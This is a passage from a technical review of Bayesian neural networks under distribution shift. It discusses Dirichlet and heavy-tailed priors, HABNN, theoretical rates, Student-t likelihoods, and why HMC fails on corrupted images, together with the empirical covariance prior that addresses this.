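Arnstad and colleagues adapt this idea to the structure of a network. In their Dirichlet scale mixture prior, each node has a variance budget, which it divides among its $p$ incoming weights. For the weight from input $k$ to node $j$,

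$$w_{jk} \mid \tau, \lambda_j, \xi_{jk} \sim N(0,\ \tau^2\tilde\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}), \qquad (\xi_{j1},\dots,\xi_{jp}) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$$

The Dirichlet distribution produces random shares $\xi_{jk}$ that are positive and add up to one. The node's own scale $\lambda_j$ has a half-Cauchy distribution in one version, the Dirichlet horseshoe, and a half-Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom in the other, the Dirichlet Student-t. The tilde marks a cap on very large scales, which earlier work introduced for the horseshoe:

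$$\frac{1}{\tau^2\tilde\lambda_j^2} = \frac{1}{\tau^2\lambda_j^2} + \frac{1}{c^2}$$

The cap keeps the budget $\tau^2\tilde\lambda_j^2$ below $c^2$. With $c^2 = 4$, the cap hardly changes a budget of 0.01 but reduces a budget of 10,000 to just under 4. In the experiments, $c^2$ is random, with a prior mean of 4.

The number $\alpha$ controls how evenly a node divides its budget. For a node with four incoming weights, one weight gets more than 90% of the budget in about 53% of draws if $\alpha = 0.1$, but in only 0.4% if $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha$ is very large, every weight gets nearly a quarter.

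Suppose this node has a budget of 1. The table compares an even split with one that gives 97% to the first weight and 1% to each of the others. The last three columns show the prior variance of the weighted sum that enters the node.

| Split | Standard deviations of the weights | All inputs at 1 | Input 1 moves to 5 | Input 2 moves to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
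| Uneven | 0.98, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 24.3 | 1.24 |

The two splits are indistinguishable when all inputs equal 1, but they respond very differently to a shift. Before any data are observed, each weight is equally likely to get the large share, so the average variance after either shift is 7, as with the even split. Once it is clear from the data which inputs matter, the network can become sensitive to those and almost insensitive to the rest.

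This is useful under shift if the ignored inputs are irrelevant. But an input may look irrelevant only because it hardly varied in the training data. The prior then favours a weight close to zero, and the network would usually show little extra uncertainty when that input changes. A sparse prior therefore doesn't automatically make a network more cautious on unfamiliar inputs.

The weights of a node compete for variance, but they also share $\lambda_j$, which makes their variances rise or fall together. Arnstad and colleagues show that the variances are negatively correlated if the variance of $\tilde\lambda_j^2$, divided by its squared mean, is below $1/(p\alpha)$, and positively correlated if it is above. Heavier tails on the node's scale favour positive correlation, and a tighter cap favours negative correlation.

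### Prediction, pruning and adversarial attack

The experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of 16 units and a version of HMC, so the inference is much better than in most work on BNNs. Arnstad and colleagues compared both Dirichlet priors with a Gaussian and with a capped horseshoe, usually called the regularised horseshoe. They used three problems:

- Friedman's function, an artificial regression problem in which only five of ten inputs matter.
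- Abalone, which asks for the number of rings in a shellfish's shell, given its measurements.
- A breast cancer dataset, which asks whether a tumour is malignant.

The Friedman columns give the root mean squared error (RMSE) with uncorrelated inputs. The noise in the Friedman data has a standard deviation of 1, so the best possible RMSE is about 1.

| Prior | Friedman RMSE, 100 points | Friedman RMSE, 500 points | Abalone NLL, 10% of data | Abalone NLL, all data | Cancer NLL |
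|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 1.15 | 2.53 | 2.10 | 0.129 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.11 | 2.43 | 2.09 | 0.101 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 2.36 | 1.11 | 2.37 | 2.10 | 0.094 |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 1.89 | 1.11 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 0.100 |

All three shrinkage priors perform better than the Gaussian when data are scarce, but the difference nearly disappears with more data. Neither Dirichlet prior is consistently better than the regularised horseshoe. On the cancer data, networks with each of the shrinkage priors classified 110 of 114 test cases correctly, compared with 107 for the Gaussian, but the Gaussian had the lowest calibration error.

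The comparison may make the shrinkage priors look somewhat better than they are. Their global scale depends on a guess at the number of relevant inputs. Arnstad and colleagues guessed four, close to the true five in Friedman's problem. They also kept the prior settings fixed across experiments, so a Gaussian with a tuned variance might have done better.

The Dirichlet priors have a clearer advantage in pruning, which means setting the smallest weights to zero. When Arnstad and colleagues pruned each sampled Abalone network separately, the error stayed nearly constant until they removed about 90% of the weights under the Dirichlet horseshoe and 80% under the Dirichlet Student-t. Under the Gaussian and the regularised horseshoe, the error began to rise at 40–50%. Abalone's inputs are strongly correlated. With uncorrelated Friedman inputs, the regularised horseshoe withstood pruning about as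 well as the Dirichlet priors.

To test the effect of competition between weights, they replaced the Dirichlet shares with independent ones with the same individual distributions. Predictions on Friedman's problem barely changed, except that the Dirichlet horseshoe's RMSE at 100 points improved from 2.36 to 1.91. But the effective number of parameters rose, and the horseshoe version tolerated less pruning. Competition therefore seems to make networks simpler rather than more accurate.

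Arnstad and colleagues also tested the cancer networks against an adversarial attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input by a small amount in the direction that increases the loss. They called an outcome safe if the attack never changed the predicted class and unsafe if it always did.

| Prior | Safe | Partly safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Regularised horseshoe | 58% | 40% | 2% |
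| Dirichlet horseshoe | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 76% | 21% | 3% |

All the shrinkage priors greatly reduced the share of unsafe outcomes, and the Dirichlet Student-t also had more safe outcomes than any other prior. The attack takes only one step, so a stronger attack might find changes that this one missed.

None of these experiments tests natural shift. The Friedman test points come from the same distribution as the training points, and the Abalone and cancer test sets are held-out parts of those datasets. The attack changes the inputs only slightly, in directions chosen to cause errors. Natural shift, such as data from another hospital, can be much larger and need not follow those directions.

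### HABNN: Student-t weights without sampling

*From Overfitting to Reliability* (Amirkhanian and Huber, 2025) introduces the Hierarchical Approximate Bayesian Neural Network (HABNN), a heavy-tailed method designed with shifted inputs in mind. As the previous section explained, a Gaussian weight whose variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution has a Student-t distribution overall. HABNN extends this to whole layers, which gives the weights a multivariate Student-t distribution.

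HABNN needs neither sampling nor gradients. It processes one training example at a time, and its posterior after each example becomes the prior for the next. A forward pass computes the mean and variance of every unit. A backward pass then compares the prediction with the label and corrects the units and weights layer by layer. Suppose that a quantity $a$, such as a weight, feeds into a quantity $b$, and that the label has moved the mean of $b$ from $\mu_b$ to $\mu_b'$. The mean of $a$ then moves in proportion:

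$$\mu_a' = \mu_a + \frac{s_{ab}}{s_b^2}\,(\mu_b' - \mu_b)$$

Here $s_b^2$ is the squared scale of $b$ before the update, and $s_{ab}$ measures how strongly $a$ and $b$ vary together. Two earlier methods with Gaussian weights, TAGI and KBNN, use the same formula. HABNN differs in how it updates the variance. It multiplies the part of the variance of $a$ that knowing $b$ would not remove by

$$\frac{\nu + r^2}{\nu - 1}, \qquad r^2 = \frac{(\mu_b'-\mu_b)^2 + s_b'^2}{s_b^2}$$

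where $s_b'^2$ is the squared scale of $b$ after the update. A large $r$ means that the example was surprising. With $\nu = 12$, the factor is 1.18 for $r = 1$ and 2.55 for $r = 4$, so a surprising example leaves the weights more uncertain. The Gaussian methods have no such factor, and surprise alone doesn't increase their uncertainty.

Each example also adds one degree of freedom:

$$\nu \leftarrow \nu + 1$$

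This follows the exact rule for a multivariate Student-t, in which observing one component adds one degree of freedom to the distribution of the others. HABNN starts at $\nu = 12$, where the tails are fairly light. At variance 1, the chance that a weight falls beyond ±4 is about 0.0009, compared with 0.006 at $\nu = 3$. After 1,000 examples, $\nu$ is 1,012 and the weights are practically Gaussian. A surprise of $r = 4$ then gives a factor of only 1.02.

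All the weights share a single $\nu$, so even weights that the data never constrain lose their heavy tails as training proceeds, although those weights could matter most on unfamiliar inputs. On all but the smallest datasets, HABNN has almost no heavy tails left by the time it makes predictions. Any benefit under shift must therefore come mainly from the heavy tails' effect on the early updates.

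The closed-form updates are also approximations. They assume that the quantities in each step are jointly Student-t, and they treat the weights as independent, as mean-field variational inference does. But they make training fast. HABNN took 1.4 seconds on Concrete, a dataset on the strength of concrete mixtures, while stochastic variational inference took 724 seconds when it also processed one example at a time.

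### HABNN on shifted inputs

Amirkhanian and Huber trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on six standard regression datasets. They altered the test inputs by multiplying them by 2, multiplying them by 0.1, or adding three standard deviations. They left the training inputs unnormalised because they believe normalisation hides signs that an input is unusual.

These tests resemble a sensor fault more than covariate shift. Doubling every measurement of a concrete mixture while keeping its recorded strength changes the relation between input and label. No model can be expected to predict the label accurately from such inputs, but a good model should give less certain predictions.

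To summarise the results, Amirkhanian and Huber define a relative error. If $\mathrm{NLL}_0$ is the score on unaltered test data and $\mathrm{NLL}_i$ the score under shift $i$, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{100\%}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{|\mathrm{NLL}_i - \mathrm{NLL}_0|}{|\mathrm{NLL}_0|}$$

Dividing by the original NLL is a mistake, because an NLL for a continuous outcome can be positive, negative or zero. Measuring the outcome in different units adds a constant to every NLL, which leaves the differences in the numerator unchanged but can bring the denominator arbitrarily close to zero. On Naval, a dataset about the wear of ship engines, TAGI had an original NLL of −0.20 and a relative error of 68,640%. It did fail badly there, with an NLL of 341 on doubled inputs. But if its original NLL had been 2.88, like HABNN's, the same shifted scores would have given a relative error of about 4,700%.

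The absolute value also counts improvement as error. HABNN's relative error on Naval was 65%, even though its NLL fell from 2.88 on the original inputs to between 0.67 and 1.49 on the shifted ones. The measure favours models that are equally bad with and without shift. On Energy, a dataset about the heating needs of buildings, KBNN had the best relative error, 0%, although its NLL was higher than HABNN's on the original inputs and under all three shifts.

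The published percentages don't follow the formula. They match a calculation that adds the signed changes and takes the absolute value only at the end, so rises offset falls. On Kin8nm, a robot-arm dataset, HABNN's NLL was 2.87 on unaltered data and 0.37, 0.33 and 6.03 on altered data. The formula gives a relative error of 95%, but the table lists 22%. The text also gives HABNN's average relative NLL error as 3.72%, which is its average NLL on unaltered data. The average relative error in the table is 33%.

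The raw scores in the appendix are more useful. The table below gives the NLL on unaltered inputs and the mean NLL over the three shifts, for the datasets with complete results.

| Dataset | HABNN | TAGI | Stochastic variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3.81 → 5.33 | 4.80 → 32.7 | 5.38 → 5.28 |
| Naval | 2.88 → 1.00 | −0.20 → 137 | 8.27 → 7.77 |
| Kin8nm | 2.87 → 2.24 | −0.45 → 0.13 | −0.59 → 1.70 |

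TAGI is the most informative comparison because it uses similar updates with Gaussian weights. HABNN avoided TAGI's extreme failures on Energy and Naval, but it did worse than TAGI on Kin8nm both before and after the shift. This is some evidence that heavy tails can prevent severe overconfidence, though the two methods may differ in other ways.

HABNN may also look stable because it learned little. A model that barely responds to its inputs will change little when they shift. HABNN's RMSE on unaltered inputs was 9.7 on Energy and 15.3 on Yacht, a dataset about the resistance of sailing boats. MCMC, a sampling method that uses the same version of HMC as Arnstad and colleagues, achieved 0.67 and 0.41 on them once Amirkhanian and Huber normalised the inputs. However, when Amirkhanian and Huber doubled the normalised Yacht inputs, MCMC's RMSE rose from 0.41 to 214.

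Changing the initial degrees of freedom comes closer to isolating the effect of heavy tails. Starting at $\nu = 75$ instead of 12 makes the weights nearly Gaussian from the beginning. This lowered the NLL on four of the six datasets and raised it on Energy and Yacht. These scores are for unaltered inputs, so they don't show whether heavy tails help under distribution shift.

The method also doesn't yet work well in deeper networks. On Wine, a dataset of quality ratings, the RMSE was 0.93 with one hidden layer, 16.3 with two and 65.7 with four. Amirkhanian and Huber suggest that overfitting probably caused the worse result at four layers, and they acknowledge that heavy tails may make very deep networks unstable.

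### What theory guarantees

Egels and Castillo make a stronger theoretical case for heavy-tailed weights. In *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, they prove that a network with such a prior can learn many kinds of functions at close to the best possible rate, even if its architecture is not chosen to suit the function.

They assume that the data follow $y_i = f_0(x_i) + \text{noise}$, where $f_0$ is a fixed unknown function, the noise is Gaussian, and the $x_i$ are independent draws from a distribution $P_X$ on the cube $[0,1]^d$. Their network uses rectified linear units, its depth grows slightly faster than $\log n$, and each hidden layer has about $\sqrt n$ units. Every weight is a heavy-tailed variable, such as a Cauchy, multiplied by a very small scale:

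$$w_k = \sigma_n\zeta_k, \qquad \sigma_n = \exp\!\left(-(\log n)^{2(1+\delta)}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. With 1,000 data points and $\delta$ close to zero, $\sigma_n$ is about $2\times10^{-21}$, so the prior makes almost every weight negligible. Heavy tails are what make such a tiny scale workable. The penalty for a weight of 1, measured by $-\log p(w)$, is about 49 under a Cauchy with this scale. Under a Gaussian with the same scale it is about $10^{41}$, which no realistic amount of data could overcome. The Cauchy prior can therefore suppress thousands of unnecessary weights and still allow the useful ones to grow.

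How fast any method can learn depends on the smoothness $\beta$ of the function, roughly the number of derivatives it has, and on the number of inputs $d$. The best possible squared error shrinks like

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

With $\beta = 2$, $d = 20$ and a million data points, this is 0.1, ignoring constants. If the function is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on only two variables, the 20 in the formula becomes 2 and the error falls to 0.0001. Egels and Castillo prove that their posterior achieves this faster rate, up to logarithmic factors, even though the prior contains no information about the function's smoothness or compositional structure. Earlier Bayesian results of this kind required a prior over architectures or over which weights are exactly zero, and both make sampling harder.

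They obtain similar results when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface and when the smoothness varies between directions. The rates also hold for a mean-field variational approximation with heavy-tailed components. Most of the proofs raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. They prove the main result for the ordinary posterior with an additional prior on the noise variance. They expect their argument could extend to the horseshoe. They report no experiments.

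The theorem doesn't cover distribution shift, because it measures error as an average over the training distribution:

$$\|f-f_0\|^2 = \int \big(f(x)-f_0(x)\big)^2\,dP_X(x)$$

If the average error over the training distribution is 0.01, the error could still be as high as 1 in a region that contains 1% of the training inputs, so a test set drawn entirely from that region could have 100 times the average error. In a region that contains no training inputs, the average places no limit on the error. The result for inputs on a low-dimensional surface is the clearest example. The network learns faster because it only has to be right on the surface, so the guarantee doesn't cover test inputs off the surface.

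The theorem also concerns accuracy rather than uncertainty. It implies that the posterior concentrates around the true function where the training inputs lie, but it does not imply that networks sampled from the posterior disagree away from those inputs.

If heavy-tailed weights are independent and have finite variance, as with the Student-t at $\nu = 3$, the network converges to a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, just as it does with Gaussian weights. Each unit in the later layers sums many small contributions, so the sum becomes Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Only the tails of the first-layer weights can still affect the kernel.

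Heavy tails can persist in the infinite-width limit if the weights have infinite variance or share a random scale. Egels and Castillo cite a result in which heavier-tailed weights lead to a mixture of Gaussian processes. Amirkhanian and Huber cite one in which the posteriors of infinitely wide BNNs converge to Student-t processes. A Student-t process is a Gaussian process multiplied by a single random scale. The training labels can revise that scale, but it applies to every input equally, so heavy tails of this kind can raise a network's uncertainty everywhere but not specifically on unfamiliar inputs.

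### Heavy tails in the likelihood

Heavy tails in the prior let the data pull a weight far from zero, but they can also go into the likelihood, so that the model can largely disregard a label that doesn't fit. Under a Gaussian likelihood with variance 1, a label 10 units from the prediction pulls on the prediction with a force of 10. Under a Student-t likelihood with scale 1 and five degrees of freedom, the force is only 0.57. For a label 1 unit away, the force is 1 in both cases.

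Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, compared these likelihoods in BNNs with Gaussian priors and mean-field variational inference. On artificial data, they expected the likelihood that matched the noise to do best. With Gaussian noise and only 300 examples, the Gaussian likelihood usually did. With 3,000 or more examples, the Student-t was usually at least as good, even when the noise was Gaussian.

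They then tested 18 combinations of network and dataset, using data on a power plant's output and German electricity demand. The Student-t gave a lower mean absolute error than the Gaussian in all 18 and a better score for the whole predicted distribution in 17. Mean squared error, which gives more weight to rare large mistakes, was lower with the Student-t in 11 and with the Gaussian in three, and neither was clearly better in the other four. Calibration was about the same for both.

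Unusually, they derive the scale of the likelihood from the disagreement between sampled networks instead of giving the noise a separate variance. The networks therefore have to disagree even on familiar inputs to account for noisy labels. Their disagreement no longer separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which makes the set-up less suitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

A Student-t likelihood reacts to unusual labels, and a new test input has no label yet. It can still help indirectly under shift if the training labels contain large errors. In the one-weight model, a bad label at $x = 1$ that changes the slope by 0.2 causes an error of 0.2 there but 1 at $x = 5$. A likelihood that limits that label's influence reduces both errors.

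## Why accurate Bayesian inference failed on corrupted images, and the empirical covariance prior

The earlier experiments don't show whether BNNs do poorly on shifted data because of their priors or because of crude approximations to the posterior. The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues largely rules out the second explanation. They sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 given 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, using an isotropic Gaussian prior and no data augmentation. Each of the 720 samples took about an hour on 512 TPU chips.

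They tested the network on CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five intensities. The accuracies on corrupted photographs below are averages over 16 corruptions and all five intensities. The last column gives the share of corrupted photographs on which a method chose the same class as HMC.

| Method | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
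|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | – |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

HMC beat a single ordinary network by six points on the original photographs, but it had no advantage on corrupted ones, and at the highest corruption intensities the single network was better. Langevin dynamics, the simplest stochastic-gradient sampler, did best under corruption. The cyclical sampler, which adds momentum and a varying step size, matched HMC's predictions more closely than Langevin dynamics did but was less robust. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian method's success on corrupted data may indicate that it approximates the posterior poorly.

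At the mildest corruption level in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, HMC was less accurate than MAP (72.4% compared with 80.5%) but much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.020 compared with 0.128. A deep ensemble was still better overall than HMC. It was nearly as well calibrated (0.027) and much more accurate (83.8%), so its NLL was 0.52, compared with 0.83 for HMC.

The HMC study also compared a Gaussian prior, a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, and a logistic prior, which has slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their accuracies were 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%, and their NLLs were 0.311, 0.317 and 0.304. The logistic prior did slightly better on both measures, but each result rests on 80 samples from a single chain. The comparison also used only film reviews like those in the training set, so it doesn't show that the choice of prior family is unimportant under shift.

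A measurement in the appendix shows that, for most individual weights, the posterior was about as wide as the prior. The training data had therefore constrained these weights very little, which points towards the cause of the failure.

### How widespread the failure is

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain these results in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In their most striking example, the same ResNet-20 classified the most heavily pixelated photographs, which people can still recognise, with 44% accuracy as a BNN and 69% with MAP.

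HMC takes too much compute for many experiments at that scale, so they switched to two smaller networks, a fully connected one with two hidden layers of 256 units and a small convolutional one. For each BNN they ran one HMC chain of 100 iterations and discarded the first ten. The chain is short, but when they checked with 1,200 samples, accuracy changed by at most about three points on the corruptions they examined. The baselines were MAP and a deep ensemble of ten networks.

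On MNIST-C, a corrupted version of the MNIST digits, the convolutional BNNs consistently did worse than the ensemble and often worse than MAP. They were most competitive when the corruption rotated, sheared, scaled or moved the digit. Noise, brightness and fog hurt them most. With a Laplace prior, the convolutional BNN did no better than random guessing on brightness and fog, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

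The failure also appears when the test images come from a different source. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the MNIST networks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, which they cropped and converted to greyscale. The convolutional BNNs scored nearly 20 points below both MAP and the ensemble, while the fully connected networks all performed about the same. On STL-10, another set of ordinary photographs, BNNs trained on CIFAR-10 beat MAP but fell well short of the ensemble.

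Heavy-tailed priors didn't solve the problem. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried Student-t priors in the fully connected MNIST network. These worked better than Gaussian priors, which did worse than MAP on every MNIST corruption at every variance tested. The Student-t priors matched or beat MAP whenever the corruption moved or reshaped the digit, but they still failed badly on Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

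### A pixel that is always black

The pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example. Take one such "dead" pixel, $x_i$, and its weight $w_{ij}$ into unit $j$ of the first layer. The unit computes

$$z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

where $b_j$ is a constant called the bias and $\phi$ is the activation function. If black has the value 0, then $x_i w_{ij}$ is zero for every training image, whatever the weight. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on $w_{ij}$. If the prior makes this weight independent of all the others, which we can write as $w_{\text{rest}}$, the posterior splits into two factors:

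$$p(w \mid D) \propto \underbrace{p(D \mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{no } w_{ij}}\; p(w_{ij})$$

The posterior of $w_{ij}$ is exactly its prior, so each network that HMC samples has a new random weight on that pixel. The MAP estimate is instead the point of highest density, which is zero for a Gaussian, Laplace or Student-t prior, so the MAP network ignores the pixel.

This makes no difference until a corruption lights up the dead pixels. Suppose that 100 of them take the value 0.5 at test time and that the prior variance of each weight is 0.01, the value Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used for the Gaussian prior on MNIST. The variance that these pixels add to the unit's input is

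$$100 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.01 = 0.25$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.5. With a weight variance of 0.0001 they would add only 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05. Under MAP they add nothing.

A Student-t prior doesn't fix the problem, because the calculation depends only on the variance of the weights. A Student-t with variance 0.01 adds the same 0.25, and its tails also allow an occasional very large weight on a dead pixel. A horseshoe prior might do better, because all its weights share a global scale, and the network could learn from the other pixels that this scale is small. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues didn't test one.

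Cooling the posterior shrinks the random weights too. In directions the data don't constrain, a temperature $T$ multiplies the Gaussian prior's variance by $T$, so $T = 0.01$ reduces a variance of 0.01 to 0.0001. In the HMC study, a very cold posterior ($T = 0.001$) was about as robust as ordinary training to Gaussian noise added to MNIST. But Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that $T = 0.01$ helped with some kinds of noise, hurt on brightness and stripes, and made little difference on average.

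*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that some researchers doubt that the HMC chains in the original study explored the whole posterior. But the dead-pixel argument is about the exact posterior, so better sampling would not remove the problem.

### Why averaging does not cancel the random weights

In a linear model, averaging would cancel the effect of the random weights on the mean prediction, because these weights have mean zero. The mean would equal the MAP prediction, and the random weights would only make the prediction less certain, which is what one would want from a Bayesian method.

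A neural network isn't linear in its weights. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the digit itself gives such a unit an input of exactly 0. If the dead pixels add Gaussian noise with variance 0.25, the output is zero half the time and positive the other half, with an overall average of 0.20. With variance 0.0025, the average is 0.02. The errors don't cancel because the unit never outputs a negative number to balance the positive ones, and later layers receive such shifts from many units at once.

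Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with bounded weights. As a dead pixel gets brighter, the random weights attached to it eventually determine the predicted class of almost any sampled network, whatever the rest of the image shows. In the HMC study, a single HMC sample was right only about 20% of the time on MNIST with strong Gaussian noise, while an ordinary network was right nearly 60% of the time. Averaging the samples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

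Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that a good representation of uncertainty should still let a network classify an image that is clearly recognisable. This seems right, although one could argue that a network that has never seen a bright corner pixel should be unsure, because it has no evidence about what the pixel means. If they are right, the problem lies in the prior rather than in Bayes' rule. The isotropic Gaussian prior treats a corner pixel as just as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit, even though we expect it to matter less.

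### From dead pixels to any linear dependence

Dead pixels would be easy to remove before training, but the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training set. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for example, the data constrain only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, and it affects the network's output when a corruption makes the pixels differ.

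In general, suppose that every training input satisfies $\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0$, with the constants scaled so that their squares, including $c_0^2$, add up to 1. Under a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ on all first-layer weights and biases, the posterior of

$$\sum_i c_i w_{ij} - c_0 b_j$$

is still $N(0, \sigma^2)$, and MAP sets this combination to zero. The proof rotates the coordinates until the constant combination becomes a single input that is always zero. An isotropic Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, so the dead-pixel argument applies again. The constant $c_0$ also covers the common case in which preprocessing gives black pixels a fixed value other than zero.

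The failure can also occur without artificial corruption, because small training sets contain many such dependencies. Fifty MNIST images can vary in at most 50 of the 784 input directions, which leaves at least 734 unconstrained. With 50 training images, the BNN classified 53.4% of ordinary test digits correctly, and MAP 66.4%. With 100 images the figures were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 they were almost equal.

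To test the theory, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues computed the principal components of the training images, which are input directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The weights sampled by HMC followed the prior almost exactly along the components with the least variance, while the MAP weights were close to zero there. Noise added to the test images along the 50 components with the least variance reduced the BNN's accuracy but barely changed MAP's. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 components with the most variance.

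A convolutional network is less sensitive to dead pixels, because each filter also slides over the middle of the image. The small patches that the filter covers matter instead. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so these patches vary a lot in overall brightness but very little in a checkerboard pattern. The filter's response to checkerboards therefore stays close to its prior.

This explains much of the pattern across corruptions. Gaussian noise adds the same variance in every direction, including those in which the training patches hardly vary. Moving a digit leaves its patches almost unchanged, and convolutional BNNs performed well on the shifted images.

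The theory explains blur and pixelation less well. In the ResNet-20, blur was among the most damaging corruptions, and the 44% result comes from pixelation. Both mainly remove fine detail, so they should not shift images along many of the directions that the training data left unconstrained. The problem may lie in later layers. A hidden unit that outputs zero for every training image acts like a dead pixel for the layer above it, and a corruption might switch it on. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues describe this possibility but don't measure how often it happens.

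### The empirical covariance prior

If the problem is that first-layer weights vary too much in directions the training inputs don't cover, the prior can reduce their variance there. The empirical covariance prior, or EmpCov, does this using the covariance matrix of the training inputs. After subtracting the mean from the inputs, one computes

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

and gives the vector of weights into each first-layer unit the prior

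$$w \sim N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the distribution well defined. Along a principal component with variance $s^2$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha s^2 + \epsilon$. A dead pixel has zero variance, so the prior variance of its weight is just $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the 100 dead pixels from the example add a harmless 0.0025 instead of 0.25.

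The convolutional version replaces $\Sigma$ with the covariance of all the patches that the first layer's filters are applied to. It resembles the correlated Gaussian prior that Fortuin and colleagues tested, which also favours smooth filters but uses a fixed formula for the correlations instead of estimating them from the images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues regard EmpCov as a legitimate prior even though it depends on the training set, because it uses only the inputs and not the labels.

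EmpCov treats directions with little variance as unimportant. Zellner's g-prior, which is older, does almost the opposite. It uses the inverse of the covariance matrix and so gives *larger* weights to directions with less variance, as Wang and Aitchison (2022) point out in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 along one component and 0.04 along another. Under an isotropic prior, the first contributes 100 times as much as the second to the prior variance of a first-layer unit. Under EmpCov it contributes 10,000 times as much, ignoring $\epsilon$, and under Zellner's prior the two contribute equally. Wang and Aitchison suspect that EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions are mostly uninformative, and that Zellner's prior suits data whose useful inputs have very different scales.

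### What EmpCov fixed

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used EmpCov in the first layer and a Gaussian prior in all the others. EmpCov improved accuracy on most shifts for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains on noise, SVHN and STL-10. Both BNNs became competitive with deep ensembles. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, EmpCov was the only BNN variant that consistently matched the ensemble on NLL and calibration error, so it improved the predicted probabilities as well as accuracy.

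Even with EmpCov, the BNN did worse than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The experiments didn't include EmpCov on the ResNet-20, so they don't show whether it would fix the failure on pixelated photographs that motivated the work.

An experiment on digit images shows a more basic limit of EmpCov. The training images contained ten extra pixels that perfectly revealed the class, and the test images did not. EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and made almost no difference for the convolutional network (64.4% compared with 64.3%). The misleading pixels varied a great deal in the training set, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. EmpCov protects against inputs that start to vary at test time, but not against inputs that stop being informative.

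EmpCov can also favour irrelevant features. If people wrote digits on many kinds of patterned wallpaper, the wallpaper might vary more than the digits, and EmpCov would then favour the wallpaper. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues therefore also tried priors that keep the principal components but replace their measured variances with $\lambda^k$ for the $k$-th component, where $\lambda$ is below 1. A fast decay helped against Gaussian noise and zigzag lines, and a slow one helped against fog and shifted digits. No single setting was best for every corruption, so it is hard to choose $\lambda$ without knowing in advance which corruptions to expect.

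### A prior on the sum of the filter weights

EmpCov improved the convolutional network only slightly overall on MNIST. It raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% on Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% on impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. But it helped little on brightness and fog, and it was slightly less accurate than the Gaussian prior on stripes.

Brightness and fog change the average value of the image. In the network's input units, they raise it by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel has a simple effect on a filter with weights $w_{ab}$, where $a$ and $b$ are positions in the filter. Away from the image border, every output of the filter changes by

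$$c\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}$$

The filters in this network have 25 weights. If each had an independent prior variance of 0.01, their sum would have variance 0.25, and brightness would change the filter's outputs by a random amount with standard deviation 0.72. If the change is negative and large enough, the rectified linear units that follow output zero across the whole image, and everything the filter had detected is lost.

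EmpCov probably doesn't prevent this because overall brightness is one of the main ways in which patches vary. It therefore leaves plenty of room for filters whose weights add up to a large number. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues instead multiply the usual Gaussian prior by a Laplace density on the sum:

$$p(w) \propto N(w \mid 0, \sigma^2 I) \times \text{Laplace}\Big(\sum_{a,b} w_{ab} \,\Big|\, 0, \gamma^2\Big)$$

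A small $\gamma$ pushes the sum of a filter's weights towards zero. A filter whose weights sum to exactly zero responds to edges but not to uniform changes in brightness.

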